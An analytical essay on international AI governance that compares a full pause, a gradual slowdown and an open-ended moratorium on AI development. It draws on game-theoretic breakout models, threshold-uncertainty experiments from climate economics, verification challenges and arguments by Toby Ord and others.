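Gan models agreements to stop, not agreements to slow down. One of Gan's formulas, for two countries with equal capability and compute, can also describe a slowdown. Suppose a breakout succeeds once it has gained a year's worth of ordinary progress. The time it needs is

(12 / ln 2) × ln(1 + 2^(−h/12)) months

where h is the number of months of progress that the agreement has held back. With nothing held back, a secret programme needs 12 months. After a one-year pause, h is 12 and it needs about seven months. After one year at half speed, h is only 6 and it needs about nine. After two years at half speed, h is also 12, and the answer is again seven months.

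A mild slowdown therefore weakens an agreement more slowly, but it also takes longer to produce the same delay. With Gan's payoffs, the two countries could hold back about 12.4 months of progress either way before cooperation failed.

If monitoring costs about the same each month, a short pause is cheaper than a slowdown because inspectors work for only half as long. A breakout may also be more dangerous under a slowdown, because models become more capable while the agreement is weakening. Countries that trust each other little therefore have reason to prefer the short pause. A slowdown is more attractive if monitoring is likely to improve, since it gives inspectors more time to develop cheaper methods. Either agreement would last longer if governments also limited the supply of new chips.

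### Would a definite trigger hold rivals together?

Countries also have to agree on where to stop. Economists have studied similar problems with laboratory games in which a group loses money unless its members together contribute enough to avoid a shared catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg ran such a game in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). According to their later summary, cooperation collapsed when players didn't know the threshold, meaning the total contribution needed to avoid the catastrophe, but uncertainty about the size of the loss didn't reduce cooperation.

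Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how much uncertainty groups could tolerate. They divided 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged contributions, but the pledges weren't binding. Ten groups played each version of the game.

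| Chips needed to avoid the loss | Groups that made sure of avoiding it |
|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation broke down where the theory predicted. An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents after the 5-cent return. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of 10 chips, and the others have done their part, one more chip lowers the risk by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to a player who could lose €15. If the range is 20 chips, one more chip lowers the risk by five points and is worth only 75 cents, so a selfish player keeps the money. Pledges also became less reliable. When the threshold was known, 98 percent of players contributed at least as much as they had pledged, compared with 18 percent when the range was widest.

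Estimates of the AI threshold are much less precise than this, and developers don't know how likely each possible threshold is. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports another experiment, in which cooperation suffered most when players didn't know these probabilities either. Fear of an uncertain threshold probably won't hold AI rivals back by itself.

A definite trigger, such as a time horizon of 40 hours, lets everyone see what counts as a violation, but that solves only part of the problem. In the experiment, a group that fell one chip short of a known threshold was certain to lose the money, whereas a company that slightly exceeds a trigger set well below the danger may suffer no harm. The agreement therefore has to include a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend the same for climate agreements, and cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol,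 which protects the ozone layer, as a successful example. A low, definite trigger with an automatic penalty should coordinate rivals better than a shared fear of an uncertain threshold.

Better evidence during a slowdown could help if it were precise enough. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six play a ten-round game in which the threshold could at first be anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it was between $108 and $132. They cooperated more and were less likely to suffer the loss, though not reliably so. A warning that it was between $84 and $156 didn't help.

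Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an earlier game with a known threshold, in which groups had to reach an intermediate target by the midpoint. This made them modestly more likely to reach the final target. An agreement with a definite limit at each stage might work for a similar reason.

These players were mostly young people on university campuses, and they risked only small sums. AI rivals would probably find it harder to cooperate, because they could win a market or a military advantage by leaving the others behind. But an agreement among two or three countries may be easier to reach than one among ten players.

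### Which limit is easier to check and keep?

Inspectors enforcing a full stop have to find out whether anyone is still advancing capability. With a partial limit, they also have to measure how much capability work each company is doing and decide what counts as such work. A company might relabel capability research as safety work or customer service, and could dispute the inspectors' accounting if they accused it of exceeding its share. Gan's game assumes that every finding is true and public. That assumption is more realistic for a full stop, because any large training run inspectors find is a violation.

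Closer inspection can also deter countries from joining. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to check compliance can threaten a country's security. Inspectors who classify individual experiments would learn more about a rival's methods than inspectors who check only for large training runs.

A full stop is still hard to verify if companies keep their chips running for customers and safety research. Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit focused on extinction risk from AI, favour a worldwide halt in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. But their open research questions include which computing resources governments would have to monitor during a halt, and how.

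A full stop makes violations easier to recognise, but it also makes small ones more rewarding. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a lab that secretly uses 5 percent of its compute for research during a full stop works at √(5 ÷ 50), or 32 percent, of its full speed. If the rules already allow 5 percent, secretly using another 5 percent raises its speed only from 32 to 45 percent.

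Physical measures avoid many of these problems. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, discussed several, including chips that report their location and matched reductions in compute. He recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union sawed bombers in half and left the pieces on runways for the other side's spy planes to see. Rivals could similarly destroy equal numbers of chips. This would be much easier to confirm than how a company divides its compute, and it would lengthen response times because nobody could use those chips in a secret programme.

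A partial limit is also easier to weaken gradually than a full stop. Suppose a cap lets compute double every year, so that it grows fourfold in two years instead of 16-fold. If companies persuade regulators to raise the cap by an extra 10 percent each quarter, compute grows 8.6-fold, and more than half of the intended slowdown, measured in doublings, is gone. No single increase seems large enough to justify abandoning the agreement. Under a full stop, anyone who wants an exception has to argue for restarting development, which attracts more attention.

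### Crowding below the limit, and the case for a moratorium

Ord warns that many developers could crowd just below a limit, ready to race when it is lifted. Whether this happens depends on the type of limit. A mutual pause stops everyone where they are and preserves the gaps between them, whereas a ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets everyone below it keep advancing. If the ceiling lasts long enough, several developers will have caught up with the leader by the time it ends.

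Gan's models suggest that this would make the restart more dangerous. Closely matched countries have less time to respond to cheating, and each lab races harder when it has more competitors. With Gan's settings, labs devote 11 percent of their compute to capability research when there are two of them, 50 percent when there are three and 95 percent when there are four.

Ord prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause. In his usage, a pause implies that development will resume automatically, whereas a moratorium continues until society decides there is a compelling case for ending it. He argues that nobody has yet shown that superintelligence would be safe, or that anyone has the legitimacy to create it. Developers and investors would also have no restart date to prepare for. Barnett and Scher's halt would similarly last until researchers had justified confidence that they could continue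 without catastrophic risk, which might take decades.

Ord accepts that a moratorium could provoke a backlash or let unused compute build up, but he thinks it could also become easier to maintain as people got used to it and speculative investment declined. In Gan's model, agreements instead become harder to keep, but the model assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever governments do. If a moratorium reduced investment in chips, countries would keep more of their response time. Ord suggests that governments could also restrict the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment. Without lower investment or such restrictions, an open-ended moratorium would face the same shrinking response times as Gan's pause.

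He also expects moral norms to help with enforcement. Governments don't keep inspectors in every laboratory to prevent human cloning, he says, because people have come to believe it is wrong. A similar norm could support a ban on superintelligence, but people seem less likely to feel the same way about compute that doubles every six months instead of every year.

A gradually rising limit avoids releasing all developers at once. They may still cluster just below it, but they can advance only as fast as it rises. But if the next stage looks dangerous, no developer will have enough of a lead to stop safely alone, so the whole group will have to agree to pause.
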